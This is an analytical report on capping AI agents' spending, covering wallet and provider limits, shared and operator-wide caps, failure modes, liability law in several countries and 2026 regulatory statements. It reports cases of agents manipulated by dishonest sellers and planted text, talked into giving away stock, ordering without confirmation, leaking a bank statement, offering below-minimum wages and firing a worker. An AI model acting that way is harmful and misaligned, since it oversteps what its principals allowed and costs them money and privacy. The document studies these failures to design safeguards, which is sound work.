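A programmable wallet is the best fit for a daily or monthly cap. An ordinary allowance counts down as the agent spends it, but it covers only one spender and one coin, and it does not renew each day. If the bus company has $1,000 in a wallet and gives each of two sub-agents an $80 allowance, they can spend $160 in total. To limit them to a combined $100, a programmable wallet has to count both agents' payments towards one total.

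A blockchain processes transactions in a single order, even when they are submitted at the same time. If two sub-agents each submit an $80 payment against a $100 limit, the wallet can accept whichever is processed first and reject the other, as long as it updates its total when it checks each payment.

A cap enforced by the wallet works less well when agents settle later. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which agents exchange signed payment updates off the blockchain and settle the combined amount in one transaction. The wallet can check only that final settlement, so whoever keeps the running balance until then has to enforce the limit. A seller might also deliver goods on receiving a signed payment, before the blockchain records it. If the wallet then rejects the payment, the cap protects the buyer but the seller goes unpaid.

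### One ledger or several providers

A mobile money issuer can enforce a shared limit more easily because it keeps each subscriber's balance in a single ledger. If two programs try to pay from the same M-Pesa account at once, Safaricom can process one request and update the balance and the day's total before considering the other. The limit then holds however many phones, programs or sub-agents send requests, and whether or not they keep accurate records.

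The bus company could get similar protection by opening all ten depots' accounts with one provider that also applies a shared limit. The depots normally spend about $60,000 a week in total, or $12,000 on each of five working days, so the company could keep the limit of $2,000 a day for each depot and add a shared limit of $12,000 a day. The depots' own limits add up to $20,000 a day, but the depots couldn't spend more than $12,000 between them because the provider counts every payment against both limits. If all ten AI agents started ordering useless parts on a Monday and a mechanic noticed on Wednesday, the company could lose at most $36,000 instead of $60,000.

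A shared limit lets a busy depot use money that a quiet one does not need, which a fixed split would prevent. But six faulty agents could use up the day's $12,000 and leave the other four depots unable to buy anything. All the depots also depend on one provider. If its ledger is unavailable, the provider has to refuse every payment to be sure of staying under the cap.

The provider's limit covers only the accounts in its own ledger. Suppose the company gives one AI agent a prepaid card, a stablecoin wallet and a mobile money account, each holding $100. Even if each provider enforces its limit perfectly, the agent can still spend $300. Similarly, AI companies can cap what a customer spends on their own models, but *Token Budgets* points out that these caps can't cover several companies at once.

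Even a single wallet may have separate limits. *AESP* keeps a separate total for each coin on each blockchain and does not convert between them. A policy that allows $100 in each of two dollar stablecoins therefore allows $200 in total, and the same coin on a second blockchain needs its own limit. A combined cap would have to convert every payment into one currency before reserving the money.

The simplest way to keep one cap across several providers is to divide it in advance. If an agent has $40 on a card, $30 in a wallet and $30 in a mobile money account, with no refills or credit, it can't spend more than $100, even if the providers never communicate. But it can't make a $50 purchase from any one account, despite having $100 in total.

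The company could instead keep only $10 in each account and refill the accounts from a prefunded central account holding $70. The total is still $100, and more of the money can go wherever the agent needs it. But each refill takes time, and the company must count any money it adds to the central account towards the agent's maximum loss.

A reservation service that covers all three accounts would use the money most efficiently. The agent would reserve $50 with the service, then pay from whichever account suited the seller, provided that account held enough. *Token Budgets* outlines such a service for model costs but leaves it to future work. The main difficulty is a lost connection, because the service would have to keep the $50 reserved until it could confirm whether the agent had paid.

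The service also needs every provider to refuse payments that lack a valid reservation. In the design by Blackburn and colleagues, software at each payment network checks for the single-use authorisation before submitting a payment. They acknowledge that existing bank and card systems do not generally accept such authorisations, so ChainIT would need a separate arrangement with each network. Without one, an agent that has the card number could pay without making a reservation. For now, a company that needs a firm cap should keep the agent's money with one provider or divide it in advance.

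## Testing the cap against the ways AI agents fail

Central banks designed mobile money limits for people, who usually make a few payments a day and decide on each one separately. An AI agent can pay many times a minute, its operator can run thousands of copies of it, and it acts on text that strangers have written. Balance and flow limits contain some of the resulting harm:

| How an AI agent differs from a subscriber | Balance limit | Flow limit | What else helps |
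|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay very fast | Caps the loss | Spreads the loss over days | Alerts to a person |
| Its operator can copy it cheaply | Works only if the copies share an account | Same | One limit for each principal |
| Text it reads can manipulate it | Caps the loss | Spreads the loss over days | Fixed checks on payees and prices |
| It can misread a vague goal | Caps the loss | Spreads the loss over days | Duplicate checks and refunds |
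| It can do harm without paying | No effect | No effect | Withholding the power to do it |
| Many agents can make the same mistake at once | Caps each principal's loss but not the total | Same | A cap on the operator's total |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with small sums or simulated money. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, noted in *Agentic Payments: Wenn Zahlungen denken lernen* (September 2026) that payments by AI agents still had only a small market share.

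### Speed

A thief with a stolen PIN needs a couple of minutes to empty a full M-Pesa account. An AI agent could empty one in seconds, but it still couldn't spend more than the balance. For the Denver family, whose agent has $200 and no credit, speed only affects how soon the money is gone. The $150 daily limit leaves at least $50 unspent until the next day.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, recently gave agents fixed balances of this kind. Three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours without human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses from $18 to $503, which add up to $2,742 of the $15,000. No business lost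 its whole balance, but at the same rate the worst would have done so in a little over six days, too soon for an owner who checked once a week to stop it.

A provider could use software that flags unusual payments instead of setting a fixed limit. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested such software on simulated payments modelled on a real service. The software flagged 11% of the sessions in which an agent paid abnormally fast, but also 6.5% of honest sessions. The test included only 37 fast sessions, so the difference could be chance. A flow limit doesn't depend on detecting suspicious payments, because the provider refuses any payment that exceeds the limit.

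Human review is too expensive for very small payments. The median payment in the real service was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul estimate that checking payments becomes worthwhile at a median of about $0.05. A person can therefore reasonably review a $140 grocery order, but an agent that buys data by the request needs automatic limits.

### Cheap copying

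A subscriber who wants a second mobile money account needs another registered SIM card or another provider, but the operator of an AI agent can start a second copy almost for free. The limits still cap total spending if all copies pay from one account and the provider reserves money before each payment. If each copy has its own account, the total they can spend grows with the number of copies.

An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how copying an agent could multiply a person's spending limit. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got an AI agent with $100 to buy and sell personal belongings in an office market. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with a copy of each person's agent in every version, but honoured the deals from only one. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners to approve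 any of them. If Anthropic had honoured the deals from all four, each person's $100 budget could have become $400.

The limit therefore has to apply to the principal, however many agents or accounts the principal has. Fraud software could also look for copies. Srivastava and Paul list an organisation's total spending and its other agents as useful evidence, but none of the software they tested uses it.

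### Manipulation by text

AI agents read product pages, reviews and sellers' messages, any of which may be dishonest. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how agents handle such dishonesty in a simulated market where they ordered meals and hired contractors for customers. Some attacks on weaker models redirected all payments to the dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

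The best models of 2026 are also hard to fool, but cheaper models from the same year are not. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real stablecoins. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers and similar traps, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Astra and Luna is very large.

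Agents also lose money to fraud when they run a business for longer. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran online shops through a simulated year five times, starting with 100,000 yuan. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. Every model bought from some of them, sending them between 0.12% and 20.11% of its purchase spending. The most profitable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended the year with an average of 1.43 million yuan, so an owner who watched only the balance would have thought everything was going well, even though 18% of the model's purchase spending went to fraudulent suppliers.

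A balance limit caps what a manipulated agent can lose, and a list of permitted payees restricts who can receive the money. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed thousands of attacks from a public contest. AI models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, but none got through in 69,297 trials with a fixed check on the recipient. The owner still has to choose the payees carefully. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 943 of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. A list that automatically added every past supplier would have approved the repeat orders.

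A payee list also doesn't stop an approved seller from overcharging. If a supermarket charges $130 for a $100 order, the payment goes to a permitted payee and fits within the Denver family's limits. The software that Srivastava and Paul tested caught only 3% of overcharging sellers. In their simulated traffic, about one in seven honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, so a stricter rule would have blocked many legitimate orders.

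Overcharging is easier to catch when the seller commits to a total before payment, because the provider can refuse any higher charge. An agent can also compare the quote with the seller's public price list, but in *Agent Money Benchmark* the 12 models accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price.

### Honest mistakes

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that his AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and couldn't explain why. According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself, so his approval didn't catch the mistake.

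In *Project Deal*, an agent bought an employee the same snowboard the employee already owned. The agent had only a short interview to go on, and the employee couldn't intervene. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a woman who asked an AI agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one without the usual confirmation, using the refund for the first swimsuit. Refunds to an AI agent's account can pay for new mistakes, so the provider should hold them until a person reviews the account.

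A balance limit would have kept any of these mistakes from becoming very expensive, but it probably would not have prevented them. Most honest mistakes cost about as much as an ordinary purchase, so a limit high enough to allow ordinary purchases would allow most of these mistakes too.

Lowering the limit can make things worse. In one task in Chen and colleagues' *Agent Money Benchmark*, two models each had a budget of $0.024. Each made 12 purchases at $0.001 and then needed a company filing it had already bought. The original seller asked for another $0.001. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and paid a different seller $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the original seller again, for a total of $0.013. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet for the duplicate payment. A budget of $0.015 would have blocked Opus's $0.010 payment but still allowed Sonnet's duplicate one.

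The 12 models paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay for the same thing twice. A provider can catch many duplicates by giving every intended purchase its own reference and refusing a second payment with the same reference. The software that Srivastava and Paul tested flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice. The reference has to identify the purchase rather than the payment attempt, or an agent that retries will create a new reference and the payment will look new.

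Sometimes the seller doesn't provide enough information for the agent to follow its instructions. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent with a fixed budget for a three-night stay at a resort. The resort's page gave a nightly rate but did not mention tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. A prefunded account would refuse a final charge above its balance, but if the agent had already booked the room, the resort might still claim the money from the agent's principal.

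Larger mistakes can build up slowly. Ten of the 90 simulated years in *E-Commerce Bench* ended in bankruptcy. In one, the agent filled four shops with stock in January, couldn't sell it and went bankrupt in May. Each purchase may have looked sensible at the time. A lower flow limit would have given an owner more time to notice the unsold stock, but only if the owner was checking.

### Harm that is not a payment

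In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses became rare in the second phase, which used Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and stricter procedures. The agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

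That check did not cover promises. An employee asked the agent to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January. Under the proposed terms, the customer would buy 400 pounds of onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price rose above $0.65 a pound. At $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400. The shop would have paid nothing when it made the contract, and its possible loss had no maximum. The agent was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. The agent also began negotiating to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

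Balance and flow limits wouldn't have stopped other agents from dismissing people, giving away goods or revealing private information. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, forgot a policy it had written and then dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. InternetUA reports that an entrepreneur's agent posted his bank statement in a company chat.

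Running the model can also cost more than the agent's purchases, and the money often comes from a different account. In the research tasks in *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on running the model. With a $200 cap on purchases, it could answer about 29,000 questions before reaching the cap, and running the model would cost almost $65,000. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days the café's model costs at least as much as the day's revenue. Model costs need their own cap, as the 63 budget overruns in *Token Budgets* showed.

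To prevent other harm, the principal has to withhold the power to cause it. The Denver family's agent needs to order food but doesn't need to sign contracts, read bank statements or send messages to strangers. If an agent does need one of these powers, a person can approve each use. Such approval is more practical for contracts than for ordinary payments, because most agents should rarely need to sign a contract.

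### When every agent makes the same mistake

Thousands of AI agents might all buy the same wrong thing, because they can use the same model and read the same page. The Bundesbank lists herd behaviour by similar agents among the risks to the payment system. Mobile money subscribers sometimes act together too, as when many Ugandans withdrew their money after the 2016 shutdown, but they rarely all make the same mistaken purchase.

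Agents running on the same model can behave very consistently. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times a seller asked it to, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Using several models would therefore limit how far this mistake could spread, but it would help less with habits that different models share. In *Magentic Marketplace*, every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. A dishonest seller who replied fastest in that market would have had an advantage with all of them.

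An AI supervisor may share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic added an AI manager that had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, since both used the same model.

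Mistakes that many agents make together can be dangerous even if they don't raise the average loss. Suppose 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance this year of making a serious mistake that loses $200. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 agents will make one, and the total loss will almost certainly be close to $200,000. If either all the agents make the mistake or none do, the average loss is still $200,000, but there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $20 million. An operator with $300,000 saved for refunds could almost certainly pay them all in the first case, but in the second it would have a 1% chance of a loss far larger than its savings.

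### Would a cap on the operator's total help?

Suppose 100,000 families use one company's shopping assistant, and each has $200 in a prefunded account with the same payment provider. A misleading offer appears on a popular website, and within an hour every agent buys a $200 voucher that its family can't use. No family loses more than $200, but the seller receives $20 million. A daily limit of $150 per family would have blocked these purchases, but $150 vouchers would still have brought the seller $15 million.

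As with the duplicate grocery order, safeguarding doesn't detect the problem. To limit the total, the provider would have to add up the payments from all the operator's agents.

If each family normally spends $140 a week, the operator's agents spend about $2 million a day. Suppose they normally spend $200,000 in the busiest hour, and the provider caps them at $400,000 an hour. At $20 million an hour, the voucher purchases would reach the cap after 72 seconds. About 2,000 families would have bought a voucher, and the other 98,000 would still have their money. The provider should then keep payments blocked until a person has reviewed them. If the cap reset automatically, the agents could spend another $400,000 every hour, or $4 million over ten hours.

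The cap's main drawback is that it sometimes blocks legitimate orders. If a storm warning leads families to order $1 million of groceries in an hour, the provider refuses $600,000 of them, or about 4,300 orders of $140. A few faulty agents can also use up the shared limit, as with the bus company's depots.

Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often false alarms and real mistakes occur. Suppose two false alarms a year each delay $600,000 of orders, and the delay costs families 5% of the orders' value. The false alarms then cost $60,000 a year. In the voucher case, the cap prevents $19.6 million of wrong purchases, so it is worth having if such a mistake happens more than once in about 330 years. If the seller would have refunded 90% of the money, the cap saves only $1.96 million, and the break-even point is once in 33 years. Under either assumption, the cap looks inexpensive for an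 operator of this size.

A separate cap for each seller would block fewer good orders. If the voucher seller normally receives $2,000 an hour from these agents, the provider could pause payments to that seller at $20,000. By then only 100 families would have bought the voucher, and everyone could still buy groceries. The seller could avoid this cap by using many names, so the provider would still need the overall cap.

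Neither cap covers agents at other operators. If ten companies of the same size use the same model and each has a cap of $400,000 an hour, their agents can spend $4 million on vouchers before they all reach their caps. Kenya's cap on what a small issuer may owe also applies to one firm at a time. Limiting the total across firms would require payment providers to share their figures, or the model's developer to be able to pause its use for payments.

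### Controls that work better on an AI agent

An AI agent is easier to control than a person in several ways. A subscriber would complain about an account that could pay only three shops, at most twice a day, but an AI agent loses nothing from such limits as long as it can do its job. It can also follow a procedure every time. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes in the second phase of *Project Vend* was to make the AI shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

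An operator can also test an AI agent before customers use it, whereas a mobile money issuer can't find out in advance which subscribers will pay a dishonest seller twice. An operator could have run Sonnet 5.5 through the payment tasks, seen it pay again nine times out of nine, and added a duplicate check. The operator can also release a new model gradually. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 families get it at first, a mistake it introduces can cost them at most $200,000 in total before their accounts are refilled.

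Software can keep much better records than people do. Google's payment protocol, AP2, creates records that can show what information each party received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI model periodically checks the complete histories of the company's agents for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody could examine a subscriber's decisions in such detail. But records don't always explain a decision, as Smith found when his agent could find no note of why it had chosen four cartons of eggs.

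An operator that runs all its agents on its own servers can pause them together. Pausing 100,000 shopping assistants would be less harmful than freezing 100,000 subscribers' accounts, because people would have to do their own shopping for a while, but a freeze would leave many unable to buy food or get home. How much money a pause saves depends on how quickly it starts. In the voucher case, the agents spend about $333,000 a minute, so they would spend about $5 million if the operator's staff took 15 minutes to notice and react.

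## Assigning liability, identity checks and supervision

Pausing an AI agent stops further payments, but someone still has to bear the cost of those it has already made. The provider should refund any payment above the cap, because it promised to refuse such payments. Liability is harder to assign for a payment within the cap that the principal did not want, such as one for a second order of groceries, because the provider followed its rules and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

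### Kenya's two liability rules

Regulation 14 of Kenya's 2014 Regulations, as printed in the Kenya Gazette, makes an issuer liable to its customers for what its cash agents do within the scope of their agreements. The agreements cannot exclude this liability. If a cash agent takes a customer's notes and credits the wrong phone, the customer can claim from the issuer, such as Safaricom, without having to pursue the shop. This is reasonable because the issuer chooses its cash agents and has to train and oversee them.

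A shopping assistant works for the customer, not the issuer. The rule covers only people who provide payment services on the issuer's behalf, so an issuer is not liable for software that a customer chose. It might be liable for the mistakes of the software's operator if it appointed that operator to serve its customers. This gives issuers an awkward incentive to let customers connect any AI agent they like instead of vetting and appointing operators.

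Regulation 28, which makes the issuer liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge, works well enough for a stolen PIN. It is hard to apply to an AI agent that pays with valid credentials:

- The principal knew that the agent could pay, but did not know that it would make this particular payment. If general knowledge is enough, the rule never protects anyone who uses an AI agent. If he has to know of each payment, the issuer is liable for everything the agent buys while he sleeps, including the things he wanted.
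- The customer agreement may exclude liability if the issuer proves "an element of fault" by the customer. If its terms forbid sharing a PIN, giving the PIN to software probably counts, even if that had nothing to do with the duplicate order.
- The agreement may also exclude liability if the instruction looks like the customer's own, as it does when the agent uses the customer's PIN.

The principal should therefore read the customer agreement first, because these exclusions apply only if the contract contains them. Giving the AI agent its own credential would help with the third problem, since the issuer could tell from its log whether the agent or the principal had paid, but it would not settle whether the principal had authorised the payment.

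### One $180 payment under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman keeps $200 in a prefunded account and tells her AI agent to buy running shoes for at most $100. The agent buys a pair for $180. The account holds enough money, so the provider makes the payment.

American, British and EU law all give customers a strong right to a refund if they did not authorise a payment, and much weaker rights if they did. The woman's right to a refund depends largely on whether she gave the $100 limit only to the agent or also agreed it with the provider.

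#### United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, so it would not protect the café or the bus company. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes an exception for anyone the consumer has given a means of access, such as a card or a code. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them.

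The exception applies even when the person given access exceeds the authority the consumer granted. The CFPB's official interpretation, in *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, holds the consumer fully liable in that case. If a mother lends her son a debit card to spend $100 and he spends $180, she can't recover the money from the bank under this rule.

The wording covers a son more clearly than an AI agent. Regulation E, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. A court could treat the operator as the person to whom the woman gave access, or treat the agent as a tool with which she made the payment herself. She would bear the $180 in either case, and she also has the benefit of the shoes.

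The outcome is less certain if misleading text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a stranger. The CFPB's interpretation protects consumers when a thief obtains a card or code by fraud, but an attacker who plants such text never obtains the card, because the agent keeps it and makes the payment.

#### United Kingdom

In Britain, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require a provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment, but must do so promptly once she knows about it. Regulation 76, which contains the refund duty, was still in place in August 2026, according to its page on the government's legislation site, *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*.

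A payer authorises a payment by consenting to it in the form, and by the procedure, that she and her provider agreed on. If the woman agreed that her agent could approve payments with its own credential, and it used that credential to pay $180, the provider, which did not know about her $100 limit, has a good argument that she consented. She could reply that she consented only to payments up to $100, and no rule in the Regulations deals directly with that argument.

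She is still better placed than a customer in Kenya. If she denies authorising the payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Its record that somebody used her credential is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. A Kenyan issuer with the right clause in its contract needs to show only that the instruction appeared to come from the customer.

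Her case is much stronger if she agreed the $100 limit with the provider, because a provider that let $180 through would have ignored the terms on which she gave her consent. Under the Regulations, payers and providers "may agree" on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument, but providers are not required to offer them. A provider that offers none avoids this liability, so a regulator that wants firm caps on AI agents should require providers to offer limits.

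The customer may also be able to recover an authorised payment if the seller started it, as when an AI agent leaves card details with a shop that charges the card later. She has to show that her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and that the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending. If the agent approved a price of $180 at the checkout, she can't use this rule, because the exact amount was specified. She has eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the provider has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal.

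#### European Union

The British rules began as the UK's version of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the two are still very similar. The directive also requires consent in an agreed form, a prompt refund of unauthorised payments and proof from the provider. When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss under the directive and £35 in Britain, unless she was grossly negligent or dishonest. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of the directive, but the existing rules determine liability until the new ones apply.

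Strong customer authentication is a further complication in both systems, according to Freshfields. It generally requires providers to check two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, when a user starts an electronic payment, but an AI agent has no fingerprint. In Britain, if a provider skips a check that the law requires, an honest customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment. This gives providers a reason to ask the principal to approve each payment, which removes much of the point of having an agent.

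| | She gave the limit only to the agent | She also agreed it with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| United States | She bears the $180 | She may have a claim under her account agreement, but Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer doesn't clearly help |
| United Kingdom | She probably bears the $180 | She has a good case for a refund |
| European Union | She probably bears the $180 | She has a good case for a refund |

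The refund rules fit theft better than overspending by an AI agent. A British provider has to refund the whole of an unauthorised payment, which makes sense when a thief has kept the goods, as usually happens. But if a woman's agent spends $180 on shoes despite a $100 limit, she could end up with both the shoes and her $180. It would be fairer to refund the full price if she returns the shoes and the $80 above the limit if she keeps them.

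Britain may change its rules. In July 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, acknowledged that the Regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. It consulted on whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, and which rules Parliament should hand over to the FCA. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

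### Who should pay for an unwanted purchase?

Participants in a June 2026 discussion recorded by Clifford Chance thought liability was relatively clear when a consumer gives an AI agent a predefined mandate. They also noted that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to software. A narrow mandate makes it easy to see when the agent has breached it, but somebody still has to decide whether the consumer is bound by the agent's actions.

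With a $100 instruction and a $200 account, the loss could fall on three different parties:

| What the agent did | Who should pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bought poor shoes for $90 | The principal | The agent did what she allowed, and she can still use the shop's returns policy |
| Bought shoes for $180 | The operator | It can test the agent and correct the fault |
| Spent $250 from the $200 account | The provider | It promised to refuse such payments |

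The second row contains the main change from current law. Payment rules mostly cover the customer and the provider, so a principal with a claim against the operator has to rely on her contract with the operator or general consumer law. But she cannot see why the agent ignored her limit, and the provider did not know the limit existed. Only the operator can find the fault and fix it for all its customers.

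The strongest objection is that instructions are often vague. If the woman asked for "good shoes for about $100", nobody can say whether $120 was a mistake, and a customer who regrets a purchase could falsely claim she had set a lower limit. Clifford Chance's participants expected conversations with AI agents to become more open-ended, making it less clear what the consumer had agreed to. Operators could reduce these disputes by turning each request into a short mandate, showing it to the principal and sending a copy to the provider. The provider could then refuse a $180 payment before it led to a dispute.

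A check by the provider can prevent small overruns that few people would sue over. The participants discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds a suitable product for £202, and suggested that shops would have to decide how far to let agents exceed their mandates. If the provider enforces the limit, it refuses the purchase, and the agent can ask its principal whether to pay more.

The cap also makes the operator's liability affordable. If 1% of accounts each lose $200 a year because agents disobey instructions, refunds cost the operator an average of $2 per account. The cost could be far higher in a year when many agents make the same mistake. For higher-value transactions, the participants suggested insurance or a security deposit from the operator. If an operator's agents can spend at most $400,000 before the provider pauses them, a $400,000 deposit would cover even the worst case.

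Some operators will be small or based abroad, so customers may struggle to collect from them. British law already addresses this problem for payment initiation services, which are licensed firms that start payments from a customer's bank account without holding the money. The bank first refunds the customer for an unauthorised payment, and the initiating firm must then compensate the bank if the firm was responsible. The same sequence would work for AI agents, as long as each provider accepts only operators from which it could recover the money.

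Clifford Chance's participants saw the rules for payment initiation services as a possible starting point for AI agents. Firms providing these services must not hold the payer's funds, so under the same rule an agent's operator could not hold the principal's money. They also must not change the amount or payee the payer specified. That rule works for "pay this shop $100", but if the woman specified only a maximum and let the agent choose the shop, it is unclear what the operator must leave unchanged.

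Companies can settle most of this by contract. The bus company could require its operator to pay for any order that breaks a written purchasing rule, while the bus company itself bears the cost of poor choices that follow the rules.

### Tying an AI agent to a principal and an operator

A Kenyan mobile money issuer must record the number of each customer's identity card or passport, check it against the national population register or by another approved method, and make sure the customer's SIM card is registered. The issuer then knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. An AI agent has no passport and cannot pay a refund or appear in court, so identifying it is useful only if this leads to a principal and an operator who can.

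"Know your agent" checks, which Ant's Gordon has promoted, are meant to establish this link. Participants at Clifford Chance's discussion proposed registries of verified agents to keep out bad actors. Others called identity a red herring, because an AI agent is software and the law already has ways to assign responsibility for software. They are right that a new kind of legal identity is unnecessary, but a provider still needs records that connect each payment to the people responsible for it.

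Kenya's rules for cash agents are a better model for those records than its rules for subscribers. An issuer has to record each cash agent's name and address, the people who manage it, and the number and value of its transactions. It also has to keep a register of cash agents that it has suspended or dropped, with the reasons. A similar record for AI agents could contain:

| What the provider records | What the record is for |
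|---|---|
| The principal, with a verified identity | Paying refunds and applying one limit to all of that person's agents |
| The operator, with a named manager | Recovering losses and getting faults fixed |
| A credential that only this agent uses | Telling its payments apart from the principal's own |
| Its limits, permitted payees and expiry date | Deciding whether a payment was authorised |
| The underlying model and version | Reducing limits after a major change |
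| The number and value of its payments | Spotting unusual activity |
| Suspensions, with reasons | Stopping an operator from simply moving to another provider |

The provider can keep the record rather than send it to every shop. A supermarket needs to know that the credential is valid and that the provider will pay, but not the principal's passport number. This would ease one of the problems that Clifford Chance's participants raised, the clash between online privacy and the identification that banks require.

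A credential proves less about software than a passport does about a person. Copies of an agent that share its secret key can sign payments that look the same. The credential also stays valid if the operator changes the underlying model, so the provider should require operators to report such changes.

### What regulators said in 2026

Britain's FCA has said the most about AI agents that spend money. In an April speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, its chief data officer said that purchases by AI agents demand "a fundamentally new approach" (Rusu, 2026). The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, recommended that the regulator develop a trusted framework for financial activity by AI agents, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA expects AI systems to "execute decisions within agreed parameters" in future.

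The FCA announced in October that it would develop a regulatory framework for agentic finance. The framework will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Later that month, the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together.

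The FCA set out more detailed expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the AI. Firms should work out how to recognise an AI agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from an agent or a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities this could create.

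Albu describes no requirement for a spending cap or separate funds. A few days later, the FCA said that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). These limits could include a maximum amount, but they could equally restrict which tasks an agent may perform.

A British provider could still decide that existing rules make a cap prudent. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and duplicate purchases by AI agents are now easy to foresee. A provider that gave an agent access to a customer's whole balance might struggle to explain why it had not offered something safer. It could instead accept agent payments only from prefunded accounts with limits, which would also restrict its own liability.

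In its September report, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, predicted that caps on amounts and lists of permitted payment methods would restrict AI agents in practice, much as a mandate restricts a direct debit. It named unclear liability as a risk and called for clear rules on decisions that software makes by probability. The report is an analysis for the public and places no duties on payment firms. India's limits for devices and programs that pay through UPI are much closer to a compulsory cap.

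### Dividing the supervisory roles

Kenya's central bank licenses issuers, approves their trustees, sets limits, inspects the books and can suspend a firm. An AI agent's account involves an operator as well as an issuer, and its principal should have some control too, so more parties have to share the work:

| Role | Who could hold it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The financial regulator | An industry body that operators control |
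| Trustee | An independent trustee or a bank | The operator |
| Limit setting | The regulator sets a maximum, the provider may set a lower one, and the principal chooses within both | The operator or the agent |
| Audit | A financial auditor for the money and a technical tester for the cap | Anyone who built the system |
| Suspension | The principal, the provider and the regulator, each for a different range of accounts | The operator alone |

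#### Licensing

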